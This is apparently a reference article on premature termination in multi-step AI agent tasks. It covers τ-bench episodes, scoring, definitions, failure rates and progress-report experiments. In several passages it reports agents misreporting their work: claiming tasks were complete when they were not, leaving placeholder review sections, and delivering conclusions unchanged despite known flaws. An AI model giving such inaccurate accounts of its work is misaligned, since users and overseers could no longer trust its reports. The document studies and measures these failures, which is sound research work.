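# Premature termination in multi-step agent tasks

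## How an agent episode with a simulated user runs and ends

Premature termination occurs when an AI system's run on a multi-step task ends with part of the task undone, although the system could still have done it. For example, a customer might ask an online shop's assistant to take back a water bottle and correct the address on another order. The assistant arranges the return and asks whether there is anything else, and the conversation ends with the old address still in place. Much of the evidence about this failure comes from tests in which a second language model plays the customer. In these tests, whether a run stops too soon depends on both models and on the software that passes messages between them.

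### The agent's loop

A language agent, or agent, is a language model that acts by calling tools and sending messages in a loop until something ends the loop. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as "cancel order" with an order number attached. The model writes the request and decides when to stop. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. GitHub, in the documentation of its Copilot command-line agent, calls this software "purely mechanical" because it runs whatever tools the model requests and calls the model again.

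In many loops, the model makes that decision by not calling a tool. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, keeps cycling until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, which returns control to the user. Anthropic documents the same rule for its agent toolkit. In its worked example, the agent reads some files, edits one, re-runs the tests, and then ends the loop by reporting in plain text that the bug is gone.

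The rule treats a final report, a question and a progress note the same way. An agent that writes "the return is done, next I will fix the address" without attaching a tool call hands back control, just as a finished agent does. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records an extreme case, in which Qwen3.7-max had to carry out a multi-stage research task alone. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it wrote up a hypothesis, wrote that it had completed the first stage, and added "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no experiment code and scored zero.

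GitHub's software emits an event whenever the loop ends, which means only that the agent has stopped processing. It uses a separate event for a completed task.

The meaning of "turn" varies between these systems. Anthropic counts one round of tool calls and results as a turn, while OpenAI counts everything from the user's input to the agent's reply. From here on, a turn is one message or one tool call by one party, as in the customer-service tests described below. An episode is one complete run of a task, from the first message to the event that ends it.

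### Inside a τ-bench episode

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has two imaginary businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The shop has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach the database only through 15 tools, seven of which change the data.

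Before the episode starts, the agent receives a policy document. For example, the shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per order, and only after the order has arrived. A later version also requires the agent to establish the customer's identity first, and to list the details and get an explicit yes before changing anything.

The user simulator, a language model that plays the customer, receives instructions that are hidden from the agent and give the customer an identity, a goal and some preferences. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both sums. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief." Since the policy rules out doing both on the same order, the only correct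 outcome is for the agent to return the bottle and mention both possible savings, $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues used trial runs to refine the instructions until each task had a single correct final database. For the shop, they ran every task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates.

The simulated user sends the first message. After that, the agent can send a message or call a tool at any point, and the simulated user answers each message. When the simulated user outputs a stop token, the fixed string ###STOP###, the episode ends and scoring begins.

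The agent cannot see the customer's instructions, so it learns how many things the customer wants only as the customer reveals them. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the agent reports an updated reservation and asks whether it can help with anything else, and the customer then asks to cancel another flight. A closing message, which presents the work as finished and often offers further help, can therefore be a good way to find out what else the customer wants.

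The simulated user cannot see the tool calls or their results, so it cannot check the agent's claims, such as a message saying that an address has been changed.

### A correct run

The example for the rest of this reference is a simplified relative of the Mei Davis task. A customer wants to return a water bottle from a delivered order, correct the address on a second order that is still pending, and be told the refund amount. This is a compound request, meaning one with two or more parts that the agent must complete, and each part is a sub-task. The customer mentions all three at the start. A correct run goes like this:

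1. The agent asks for the customer's email address and finds the account with a tool call.
2. It looks up both orders. The bottle cost $54.04 and its order has arrived. The other order is still pending.
3. It lists the two changes, including the card that will receive the refund, and the customer agrees.
4. It calls the return tool, and then the tool that changes the address.
5. It tells the customer that both changes are in place and that the refund is $54.04.
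6. The customer says thank you, and the simulator writes the stop token.

### Why half a request scores zero

The reward for a τ-bench episode is

r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one correct database. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, which in the example is the string "54.04".

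Suppose the agent returns the bottle and states the refund but doesn't change the address. The database then differs from the correct one in a single field, so r_action is 0 and the product is 0. An agent that makes both changes but forgets to mention the sum also gets 0, because r_output is 0. So does an agent that does nothing. There is no partial credit, so someone has to read the transcript to tell an agent that stopped early from one that typed the wrong street. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could also violate the policy by issuing the return without asking for confirmation and still get a reward of 1.

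To measure reliability, they introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take an agent that handles the bottle request correctly in three runs out of four and drops the address in the other. For this task its pass^1 is 3/4, its pass^2 is 3/6, or one half, and its pass^4 is 0. An occasional early stop thus costs little in the average score and a great deal in pass^k.

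In the original results, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a pass^1 of about 61% in the shop and a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it probably handled some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Yao and colleagues name compound requests as one of its weak points.

### When the customer has tools too

In the shop and the airline, only the agent can act on the database. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telephone company in *τ²-Bench*, where the simulated customer has 30 tools of its own for actions on a mock phone, such as switching off airplane mode or reading the status bar. They call this dual control. For these tasks, the scorer checks whether the final state meets every stated condition, such as the phone having service, so a half-finished repair fails.

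Under dual control, the simulated customer can notice when an agent has done only part of the job. In one task, the phone has two faults, airplane mode and a badly seated SIM card. In the example run, the customer turns off airplane mode at the agent's request, reads the status bar, and reports that there is still no signal, so the agent carries on to the SIM card. A simulated customer in the shop has no status bar to read, so they could not have noticed an unchanged address in the same way.

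Sierra (2026) released the current version, τ³-bench, in March. It adds spoken conversations and a banking domain in which the customer also has tools. Sierra reports in its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement that agents in the spoken tests lose track of multi-step requests, completing one part but not the rest.

### Who can end an episode

| Ending | Who controls it | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Stop token | Simulated user | τ-bench and its successors |
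| Hand-off to a human | Agent starts it, simulated user closes it | τ²-bench |
| Out-of-scope token | Simulated user | τ²-bench |
| The agent's own "done" signal | Agent | AppWorld; τ²-bench runs without a user |
| Message without a tool call | Agent | Codex and similar agents |
| Step limit | Evaluator | Any test whose evaluator sets one |

In an ordinary τ-bench conversation, the agent can't end the episode itself. Its closing message passes the turn to the simulated user, which can remind the agent of something it missed or write the stop token. An early ending usually requires the agent to present the work as finished and the simulator to accept this. The simulator can also end the conversation by mistake on its own. Barres and colleagues found simulator errors serious enough to block the task in 6% to 13% of the conversations they checked, depending on the business domain.

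Under the shop's policy in τ²-bench, the agent may hand off a customer only when the request is outside what the agent can do. The agent calls a transfer tool and then sends a fixed message telling the customer to hold. The simulator then writes a transfer token. It writes the out-of-scope token when its instructions do not give it enough information to continue.

In other setups, the agent decides when the episode ends. τ²-bench has a mode without a user, in which the agent works from a written ticket, controls the phone itself and writes the stop marker when it considers the problem solved. In AppWorld, a test built around personal apps such as email and payments, the agent ends its run with a call that records either success or failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, set aside 3,120 AppWorld runs in which the agent recorded neither, and describes the agents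 in those runs as having stopped mid-task.

Whoever runs the test sets the step limit, which is the maximum number of actions or turns before the software ends the episode. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Motif 3*, allowed 100 steps per attempt when they tested their model on the telephone tasks. The public τ²-bench leaderboard allows 100 messages, while Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the test, reports results with no limit. With GPT-5 as the agent, the unlimited runs scored 82.5% on the shop tasks, 58.0% on the airline tasks and 93.9% on the telephone tasks, against 81.6%, 62.5% and 95.8% on the leaderboard. All three gaps are smaller than the standard error of the unlimited runs. A limit of 100 messages probably changes the outcome of very few episodes for GPT-5, though it could matter more for a model that tends to repeat actions without making progress.

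### What counts as premature

Say that an episode ends at time T. Let R be the set of required sub-tasks and D(T) the set of those that the agent has completed by then. The ending is premature if

- R − D(T) is not empty, so at least one required sub-task is undone, and
- at T the agent could still have completed at least one of the undone sub-tasks, with its tools, within the policy and in the steps that remained.

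In the example, R contains the return, the address change and the refund amount. If the simulator writes the stop token after the agent has handled the bottle's return and stated the refund amount, the address change is still undone. The ending is premature because the second order is still pending and the agent has a tool for changing the address. The definition applies whether the agent forgot the address or the simulated customer ended the episode before the agent could finish, which is called an early user stop.

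Looser definitions leave out the second condition. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the task is fully complete, leaving steps missing or the solution incomplete. But some unfinished tasks can no longer be completed. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so an agent that exchanges the pet bed and forgets the chair can no longer exchange the chair. The mistake lies in the earlier call, and continuing would not help. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) includes the second condition in its experiment. Each of its 24 tasks starts once from a point where the agent may properly stop and once from a point that is "recoverably incomplete", with four more decisions and three more tool calls available. Its main measure is how often agents starting from the incomplete point stop without support for doing so.

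False success is a failed episode in which the agent says that it completed the task. The term concerns the agent's report, whereas premature termination concerns when the run ends, so a single run can show both. If the agent claims to have corrected the address without calling the tool, and the customer leaves satisfied, the run is a false success that also ended prematurely. If the agent enters the wrong house number on an order that allows only one change and then reports success, the run is a false success but did not end prematurely, because the order could no longer be corrected. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) similarly scores agents that act in physical surroundings on the state of the world and, separately, on the correctness of their final report. An agent can reach the right state and still fail because it runs out of steps before reporting it.

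If the second order had already shipped, the agent could not have changed the address, and it would have been correct to say so and transfer the customer. If the agent had the tools to make the change, a transfer would be premature, even if the agent was honest about the unfinished work. Published categories do not always separate these cases. Advani's "honest failure" covers any failed run whose last message admits inability, announces a transfer or asks "shall I proceed?" without also claiming success. It would include a run that the simulated customer ended while the agent was waiting for a yes, even though the agent needed only one more tool call to finish.

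In a loop, the episode continues without progress because the agent repeats earlier steps or the two models keep thanking each other. Bi and colleagues use separate categories for repeated steps and for agents that continue after the task is complete. If a loop reaches the step limit while the address is still wrong, a sub-task is undone but the agent has no steps left to do it. The second condition therefore fails, and the ending does not count as premature.

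## Which parts of a compound request agents leave undone, and how often

The first clear description of agents that finish only part of a request comes from a hand analysis of τ-bench runs in 2024. Yao and colleagues took one GPT-4o run for each of the 115 shop tasks and read through the 40 that failed. Four failures came from typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. The researchers blamed the agent for the other 36, which fell into three groups:

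- In 55% (20 runs), the agent passed a wrong argument to a tool, or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information.
- In 25% (nine runs), it misunderstood the shop's rules and took the wrong kind of action.
- In 19% (seven runs), it resolved only part of a compound request.

Seven runs are about 6% of the 115. The 19% is imprecise because it comes from so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35%.

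It probably also understates how often a part of the request stayed undone. If a customer asks for a tracking number and never gets it, Yao and colleagues count the run under wrong or incomplete information. One of their examples of a wrong decision is also a half-finished request. A customer named Yusuf Rossi first says he wants to make "a couple of exchanges" but describes only a keyboard. The agent finds a replacement, gets his confirmation and calls the exchange tool, which works only once per order. When the agent asks whether he needs anything else, he brings up a thermostat from the same order. The second exchange fails with an error, and the agent transfers him to a human. This ending is not premature in the sense defined above, because the agent could no longer exchange the thermostat.

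Newer models fail less often than GPT-4o. In the Inspect Evals runs described earlier, GPT-5 scored 82.5% on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, against about 61% for GPT-4o on the original version. If partial resolution still accounted for 19% of failures, it would affect about 3% of GPT-5's runs. This is only a guess, since the mix of failures may also have changed. Sierra's report on the spoken τ³-bench tests shows that the problem still occurs.

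### Stated parts and implied parts

Yao and colleagues describe two ways in which an agent can miss part of a request. One is an explicit omission, where the agent never gets to something the customer explicitly asked for at the start, such as the address in the water bottle example. Anyone can spot it by comparing the first message with the list of tool calls.

An implicit omission is harder to spot because the customer's words do not list the parts. If a customer asks the shop to correct the address on "all my orders", the required sub-tasks are

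R = { correct the address on o : o is a pending order with the wrong address }

R might contain one change or six, depending on the database, and the agent can't determine how many until it has opened every order. An agent could repeat the request word for word and still miss most of the changes. Yao and colleagues don't report separate counts for the two kinds of omission, but they print a full transcript of an implicit one.

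### The address example, turn by turn

The customer in this task is Mei Patel, who lives at 445 Maple Drive. According to her hidden instructions, she may have mistyped her address when she signed up and ordered some things. She wants to check it and possibly correct her user address and the address on all her orders. She then wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle for the easiest one available, because her child is too young for it. She is brief and polite, and her memory is "not too good sometimes".

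The correct solution changes four things in the database: the address on each of two orders, the address in her profile, and the jigsaw.

1. Mei says that she might have entered her address wrongly during her "recent order", in the singular, and asks the agent to check. The agent establishes her identity from her name and postcode.
2. The agent asks for an order number. She doesn't remember it and asks whether the agent can find her recent orders.
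3. The agent opens her profile, which gives her address as 443 Maple Drive and lists two orders. It reads out the two order numbers, without their contents, and asks which one to check.
4. She can't remember that either, but says it's the one with the jigsaw.
5. The agent opens the first order and finds perfume, dumbbells, luggage and a garden hose. It opens the second and finds the jigsaw. Both orders are pending, and both are addressed to number 443.
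6. The agent reads out the address on the jigsaw order only. Mei says that it's wrong, and asks the agent to correct "my user address and the order address".
7. After a yes from her, the agent changes the profile and the jigsaw order. It reports both changes and asks whether she needs anything else.
8. She asks whether the jigsaw has shipped, and then for an easier one. The agent finds a 500-piece beginner's puzzle, gets another yes, makes the swap and reports a refund of $7.98.
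9. The agent asks again whether there is anything else. She says no and thanks it, the agent wishes her a great day, and the simulator writes the stop token.

The agent made three of the four changes, but the perfume, dumbbells, luggage and hose are still going to the wrong address, so the reward is 0. The ending also meets both conditions for premature termination, because the agent had used 21 of the 30 allowed actions and needed only one more confirmation and one more tool call.

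Yao and colleagues write in their discussion that the agent stopped after checking only one order, which differs slightly from the transcript. The agent opened both orders and retrieved both wrong addresses, but it used the first order only to establish that it did not contain the jigsaw, and did not act on the address information.

The simulated customer was partly responsible. Her instructions mention all order addresses, but she never says "all" in the conversation, and her request at step 6 covers only one order. Perhaps the simulator failed to follow its instructions, or perhaps it was playing a customer with a poor memory. The agent did everything she literally asked for, and its closing messages were accurate. A careful human clerk would still have noticed that the other parcel had the same wrong address and asked about it, so it seems fair to count this as the agent's failure, though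 it is a less clear case than forgetting an explicit request.

### Why requests with more parts fail more often

Yao and colleagues also found that agents in the shop succeeded less often on tasks whose correct solution had more database changes. This is partly because a run counts as a success only if every change is right. For example, if an agent completes each part of a request with probability 0.95, independently of the other parts, it completes all k parts with probability 0.95^k.

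| Parts | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |

To complete five-part requests 95% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at about 99% of the individual parts.

In practice the parts are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account will get every part wrong, and one that has the new address right for the first order will probably have it right for the second. When failures cluster in the same runs, more runs succeed completely. If each of five parts succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all five succeed ranges from 75%, when no two failures fall in the same run, to 95%, when they always do. The 77% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

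Rules can create another kind of dependence, in which doing one part of a request blocks another. Exchanging Yusuf Rossi's keyboard used up the only exchange allowed on his order. Mei Patel's request could have run into a similar problem, because under the shop's policy an agent cannot modify a pending order again after changing its items. If the agent had swapped the jigsaw first, it could not have corrected the address on the same order.

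A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it takes every part to be attempted, with the same 95% chance however long the request is. Suppose instead that the agent has a 5% chance of getting wrong each part that it attempts, and also a 5% chance of stopping after each of the first four parts. Its chance of completing all five is then

0.95^5 × 0.95^4 = 0.95^9 ≈ 63%

In this model, the agent reaches the fifth part in only 81% of runs, so the last part of a request is the most likely to go undone. These numbers are only an illustration, and the address example doesn't fit them well, because the agent skipped something in the middle of the request and still completed the jigsaw swap at the end.

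The number of database changes is also only a rough measure of how many things a customer wants. Mei Davis, from the task described earlier, asks for a return, two exchanges and two sums of money, yet the correct solution contains one change. The plot also compares different tasks, so a task with five changes may involve a longer conversation or a more awkward rule as well. A cleaner experiment would add parts to the same task one at a time.

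### Research tasks that stop after the first stage

Outside customer service, the most detailed counts come from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Eight combinations of model and agent software each worked through 100 scientific research tasks alone, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each. Each task has six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing the finished report. A judging agent built on Claude Opus 5 examined the logs, code and data from every run and labelled the failures using a list of 45 patterns.

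The judge found premature termination in 129 runs, or 16.1%, and flagged it with reservations in another 108. On a sample of 50 runs, its labels matched those of human experts reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But that score covers all 45 patterns together, and the researchers place less trust in labels that require judging the agent's reasoning, including those for premature termination.

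The study defines premature termination as giving up at the first sign of trouble while carrying out the work, but the run it uses as an example had met no trouble. In that run, described earlier, Qwen3.7-max stopped after the first of the six stages with the words "Ready for your next instruction." The agent had written down what result would prove its hypothesis wrong but never ran the test.

Some very similar endings appear in the study under other labels:

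- Qwen3.7-max started a solar forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results, and asked what it should focus on next. The software then killed the unfinished job. The label is "environment interaction failure", which the judge found in 12.0% of runs.
- Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model to analyse heart scans and ended its turn, relying on a scheduled wake-up that never came. It delivered no predictions. The label is "engineering delivery failure", found in 25.1% of runs.
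- GLM-5.2 handed in a report with no review section. In the separate record of its work, the field for the review still contained the placeholder "To be filled in Stage F." The label is "superficial self-review", found in 39.9% of runs.

In each of these runs the agent stopped with a required part undone, so the 16.1% figure leaves out some early stops. Adding the percentages together would not give a total for early stopping, though, because the three labels also cover many runs that did not stop early, such as those in which the agent delivered a broken file.

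The figure would be much higher if failing to correct a known flaw counted as leaving the task unfinished. In the study's most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work during the review and then delivered the conclusion unchanged.

All the runs had fixed limits on time and on how much text the model could process. The researchers did not measure how much of either remained when agents stopped, so they can't rule out that some stopped because they were running short. This is very unlikely to explain a run that ended after 65 seconds.

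### Terminal tasks and incident investigations

In command-line work, automatic tests can show which part of a task is missing. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 5,723 practice tasks for agents that work in a computer's terminal. Each task has its own starting files and, on average, 4.27 tests that check the state of the machine after the agent has finished. If the tests check each file separately, an agent that declared a job complete after converting two of three files would fail the test for the third. The pipeline sends a test back for repair if it passes before the agent has done anything, because such a test could not detect undone work.

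This is more informative than the single score of 0 that τ-bench gives a half-finished request, but someone still has to read the log to tell whether the agent stopped early or issued a wrong command.

Investigations have implied parts too, because an agent can't tell in advance how many places it needs to look. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in large computer systems, where an alert in one service may have its cause several services away. The agents often never looked at the faulty component, even though recorded dependencies linked the alert to it. In many runs, the agent never fetched decisive evidence that existed. Much less often, it fetched the evidence and ignored it. Mei Patel's agent is one of these rarer cases, since it had opened the order with the perfume, which showed the wrong address.

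### Failures in groups of agents

MAST is a list of 14 failure types for systems in which several language agents work together, for example with one writing code and another reviewing it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and applied it to more than 1,600 runs of seven such systems, mostly on programming and mathematics tasks. Two of its types concern stopping:

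- Premature termination, where the agents end their work before they have exchanged the necessary information or met their goals, makes up 6.2% of the failures.
- "Unaware of termination conditions", where the agents don't recognise the point at which they should stop, makes up 12.4%. Typically, they carry on when they have no reason to.

In these systems, failing to recognise when to stop was about twice as common as stopping too soon. That ratio may not hold in customer service, because agents in a group can keep handing work back and forth, whereas in a τ-bench conversation the simulated customer usually ends the episode.

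Bi and colleagues decided against using MAST's data to evaluate their diagnostic tool because the labels apply to a whole run and don't record the step at which things went wrong. A label of premature termination therefore doesn't show which part of the task the agents had reached when they stopped.

Jha and colleagues applied the same list to their fault-finding agents, which each worked alone. They report that these agents frequently abandoned their plans, repeated tool calls and made malformed ones. An agent that abandons its plan can leave parts of a task undone even if it keeps working long afterwards.

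### Formal tests for stopping too early and too late

People who label runs by hand can disagree about what "too early" means. To make such judgements more consistent, Bi and colleagues wrote each failure type as a logical condition, with a language model answering the yes-or-no questions inside it. Their test for premature termination is

premature = not goalMet(last output, endReq(H))

Here H is the full history of the run. The function endReq extracts the requirements for finishing from the first step that states any, along with any required answer format. The function goalMet uses a language model to judge whether the agent's last output satisfies those requirements. If the model judges that it does not, the test reports a premature termination.

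The opposite failure is a "termination miss", in which the agent has given its final answer and then keeps working:

termination miss = there is a final output f, with further steps after it, such that continued(f, later steps)

The function `continued` checks whether the agent went on reasoning or calling tools in those later steps. A separate test looks for loops by checking whether each group of consecutive steps repeats the group just before it without progress.

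These definitions suit an agent that receives one question and returns one answer, but the first test has several problems in a customer conversation. Suppose the agent completes all three parts of the water bottle request and then ends with "You're welcome, have a great day." That last output mentions neither the refund amount nor the address, so a strict judge would report a premature termination although the work is complete. Conversely, an agent might write "I have returned the bottle and corrected your address; your refund is $54.04" without having changed the address. The test would probably pass it, because goalMet examines the output and not the database. Requests that the customer reveals halfway through are also a problem, since endReq takes its requirements from the first step that states them.

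The test for a termination miss has a similar difficulty. If a customer asks for something new after the agent reports that a return is complete, the agent should call more tools. The language model must not count the earlier report as the final answer.

Bi and colleagues tested their diagnostic tool on 303 failed runs, each made by inserting one failure into a successful agent run. With GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 answering its questions, the tool named the right failure type in 42% to 46% of runs. Asking the same models to read the whole run and name the failure gave 18% to 21%. The tool's formal conditions therefore more than doubled accuracy, but it was still wrong more than half the time. These figures cover all ten failure types together, so accuracy on premature termination alone may differ.

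### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Source | Who did the work | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | One shop agent, GPT-4o | Resolving only part of a compound request | 19% of 36 agent failures |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Eight research agents | Giving up at the first sign of trouble | 16.1% of 800 runs |
| MAST | Groups of agents | Ending before the goals are met | 6.2% of labelled failures |
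| Bi and colleagues | Several agents, with inserted failures | Stopping before the task is complete | About a tenth of 303 runs, by design |

The last row does not measure how often agents stop early on their own, because the researchers inserted those failures and spread them roughly evenly over ten types. The other rows describe failures that arose naturally, but they differ in almost every other respect. The shop agent had at most 30 actions, while the research agents took 92 steps on average. Humans read the shop runs, and a language model labelled the research runs. The definitions also differ, so the "all orders" case would not count as giving up at the first sign of trouble, because the agent met no trouble.

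The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between studies. Premature termination occurred in 16.1% of the research agents' runs in the AutoResearch study, and it made up 6.2% of the failures in the MAST data. The AutoResearch judge recorded 12,712 failures, almost 16 per run, and only 129 of them (1.0%) were cases of premature termination. As a share of failures, the MAST figure is therefore about six times as high. Even this comparison isn't a fair one, because the AutoResearch study sorts failures into 45 patterns and MAST into 14, and the finer division lowers each pattern's share.

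## Why an agent treats one finished part as the whole task

If an agent returns the water bottle and closes the conversation without correcting the address, the transcript shows what it skipped, but not why. At least five explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions:

- The model learned from conversations in which one reply answers one request. After the return, it writes the kind of message that usually comes next, even with the full request in view.
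- The model sends a progress note without a tool call, and the loop hands back control.
- The request is too far back in a long conversation for the model to use it reliably. If so, repeating the request should help.
- The model can repeat the request correctly when someone asks, but it does not act on the remaining part unprompted.
- The model keeps poor track of how much it has done, in which case its progress reports should be wrong too.

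Several of these could be true at once. The most direct evidence concerns progress reports.

### Progress reports during τ²-bench tasks

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents report their own progress during τ²-bench tasks. They did not change the tasks, the tools or the simulated customer, and added only an instruction to end every message to the customer with one of four tags.

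| Tag | When it is correct |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act and has changed nothing yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task is unfinished |
| COMPLETED | No work remains |

In the water bottle example, the correct tag between the return and the address change is POST_OBS.

The scoring software finds the correct tag for a message by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. If nothing has changed, it accepts either NEEDS_INFO or READY, because the state can't show which applies. If the state meets all the task's conditions and the agent has made any required hand-off, the correct tag is COMPLETED. In every other case, it is POST_OBS. The software determines the correct tag before it reads the agent's tag, so the agent's wording can't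 influence the result.

Eleven deployments, each a model with particular settings, ran the full set of 114 telephone tasks. Four of them nearly always left out the tag. The other seven supplied it on at least 93% of messages. Among those seven were four OpenAI models, listed here in order of release:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
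| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, which the strict scoring program could not read, so the model scored zero at every stage under strict scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped its replies about a third of the time. The table gives both models' scores after the researchers removed the wrapper.

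GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 report their progress poorly mid-task, but most of their errors understate it, which doesn't explain early stopping. On the five deployments that were weakest mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags in a valid format named a stage before any action, and 10–18% claimed completion too soon. An agent that had fixed one of two faults usually reported that it hadn't fixed anything yet. If finishing one part made the model treat the whole task as done, COMPLETED should have been the most common wrong tag.

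That explanation may still hold for some early stops, because a single premature claim can be enough for the customer to leave. If the 10–18% range holds for GPT-4.1, between about 9% and 17% of its mid-task messages claimed completion. In runs with at least two mid-task messages, it sent roughly seven per run. Wrong tags tend to cluster in the same runs, so these figures don't give the share of runs with a premature claim, but that share may not be small.

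Agents' final reports also look different from their mid-task messages. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents extended their own software in a series of steps. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and in 52% of them the agent called the step complete in its final report and named no failing check or missing requirement. Some of the difference is a selection effect, because an agent usually writes a final report once it has decided to stop, whereas Wang and colleagues scored every message.

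The tags may also be a poor measure of what the model has kept track of. An agent about to make the second of two repairs could naturally write READY, even though the instruction restricts that tag to agents that have changed nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, both mid-task tags were READY and the agent still completed the task. Wang and colleagues warn that the wrong tags don't establish that the model's internal representation of the task updates late.

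Tagging errors were most common in tasks with several parts. In the GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deployments, every mid-task tag was wrong in 62–85% of runs on picture-messaging tasks, which combine several faults, compared with 28–52% on simpler service tasks. Accuracy also fell during the middle of the task. Claude Sonnet 5 tagged 30.5% of messages correctly in the first fifth of that stretch and 5.1% in the last fifth.

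GPT-6 Astra makes the opposite error. It tagged all 726 mid-task messages correctly, but after the work was complete it often wrote a tag for an earlier stage. Excluding tasks that end in a hand-off, it never wrote COMPLETED before the customer said something like "it works now" (0 of 42 messages). Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate mid-task than after completion. These models may be waiting for the customer's confirmation, but the researchers identified confirmations only by keywords and did not test the cause. Poor tracking is therefore a much weaker explanation for early stops by the newest models than for those by GPT-4.1.

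### Testing the reports with fixed conversations

In a natural conversation, the agent's own choices determine how many mid-task messages there are and what comes before them. To control this, Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The researchers wrote the whole history in advance, including the agent's earlier messages, and asked the model only for its next reply. They did this at five points in each scenario:

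1. The agent needs more information from the user.
2. It has the information and needs the user's confirmation.
3. The user has confirmed, so the agent should call a tool and write no tag.
4. One of the two steps is done, and the agent should report this before continuing.
5. Both steps are done.

A reply can fail by calling a tool when a report is due, leaving out the tag, writing it in a broken format or naming the wrong stage. In the main experiment, seven deployments produced 50,400 replies, and six of the deployments did significantly worse before completion than after it, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, reported correctly in 97.9% of replies after both steps and 2.9% after only one.

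The mix of failures differed from that in τ²-bench. Wrong stages made up less than 2% of replies at most points and never more than 13.6%. Missing tags and unwanted tool calls were far more common. In a follow-up batch, at the points where the agent was waiting for confirmation or had done one step, 48% of replies called a tool instead of reporting and 25% left out the tag. An agent that calls the next tool breaks the reporting rule, but it is continuing the task rather than stopping early.

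Giving the model the correct stage in its prompt barely helped, so weak tracking can't be the main reason for the failures in StageIF. On the six deployments with a significant gap, the upper confidence limit for the improvement was at most a sixth of the gap. A reminder of the reporting rule, placed just before the reply, raised accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points. It reduced missing tags from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two points just mentioned, but left tool calls almost unchanged. Switching on step-by-step reasoning changed accuracy before completion by between −12.5 and +7.5 percentage points on the four deployments where the researchers could verify the switch.

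The effect was much larger when, after the first of two steps, the researchers withdrew the tool the agent needed for the second and added a note to the tool result assigning that step to another system. Across nine deployments, the share of replies falsely reporting completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, though the second step had not been done in either version.

A model might use COMPLETED here to mean that it has nothing left to do, which is a reasonable reading of the note. The researchers therefore varied the tool and the responsibility separately on eight deployments, and each change raised false completion. Reports of completion seem to depend partly on whether the agent has a next action available. In the water bottle example, an agent that thinks address changes are another team's job might close the conversation after the return, even if it can still list everything the customer asked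 for.

Asking again doesn't correct a false report that the task is complete. Across six deployments, models that had wrongly reported completion after one step were asked the same question again, 820 times in total, and answered COMPLETED every time.

### Messages that hand back control

An agent can also stop halfway without misjudging its progress, because many agent loops treat a plain message as the end of the turn. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 rely on the model's output to decide whether to continue. Several of them stop when that output contains no tool call. Wang and colleagues also read the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, and found that a text message without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished". OpenHands has a separate status for runs that are stuck, but doesn't use it in this case.

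The researchers measured the effect on results by comparing two designs. They ran 12 two-step tasks six times with each of eight deployments, for 576 runs per design. In the first design, every message needed a progress tag, and the software ended the run if the tag was missing or was COMPLETED. In the second, a message without a tool call passed the turn to the user. Agents completed 40.8% of runs under the first design and 53.8% under the second, a gap of 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4).

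This comparison doesn't isolate the stopping rule, because only the first design included the reporting instructions. Much of the gap also comes from a single deployment, Qwen3.5-35B, which completed 2 of 72 runs under the tag design and 51 of 72 under the other. Without it, the gap would be about 5 points.

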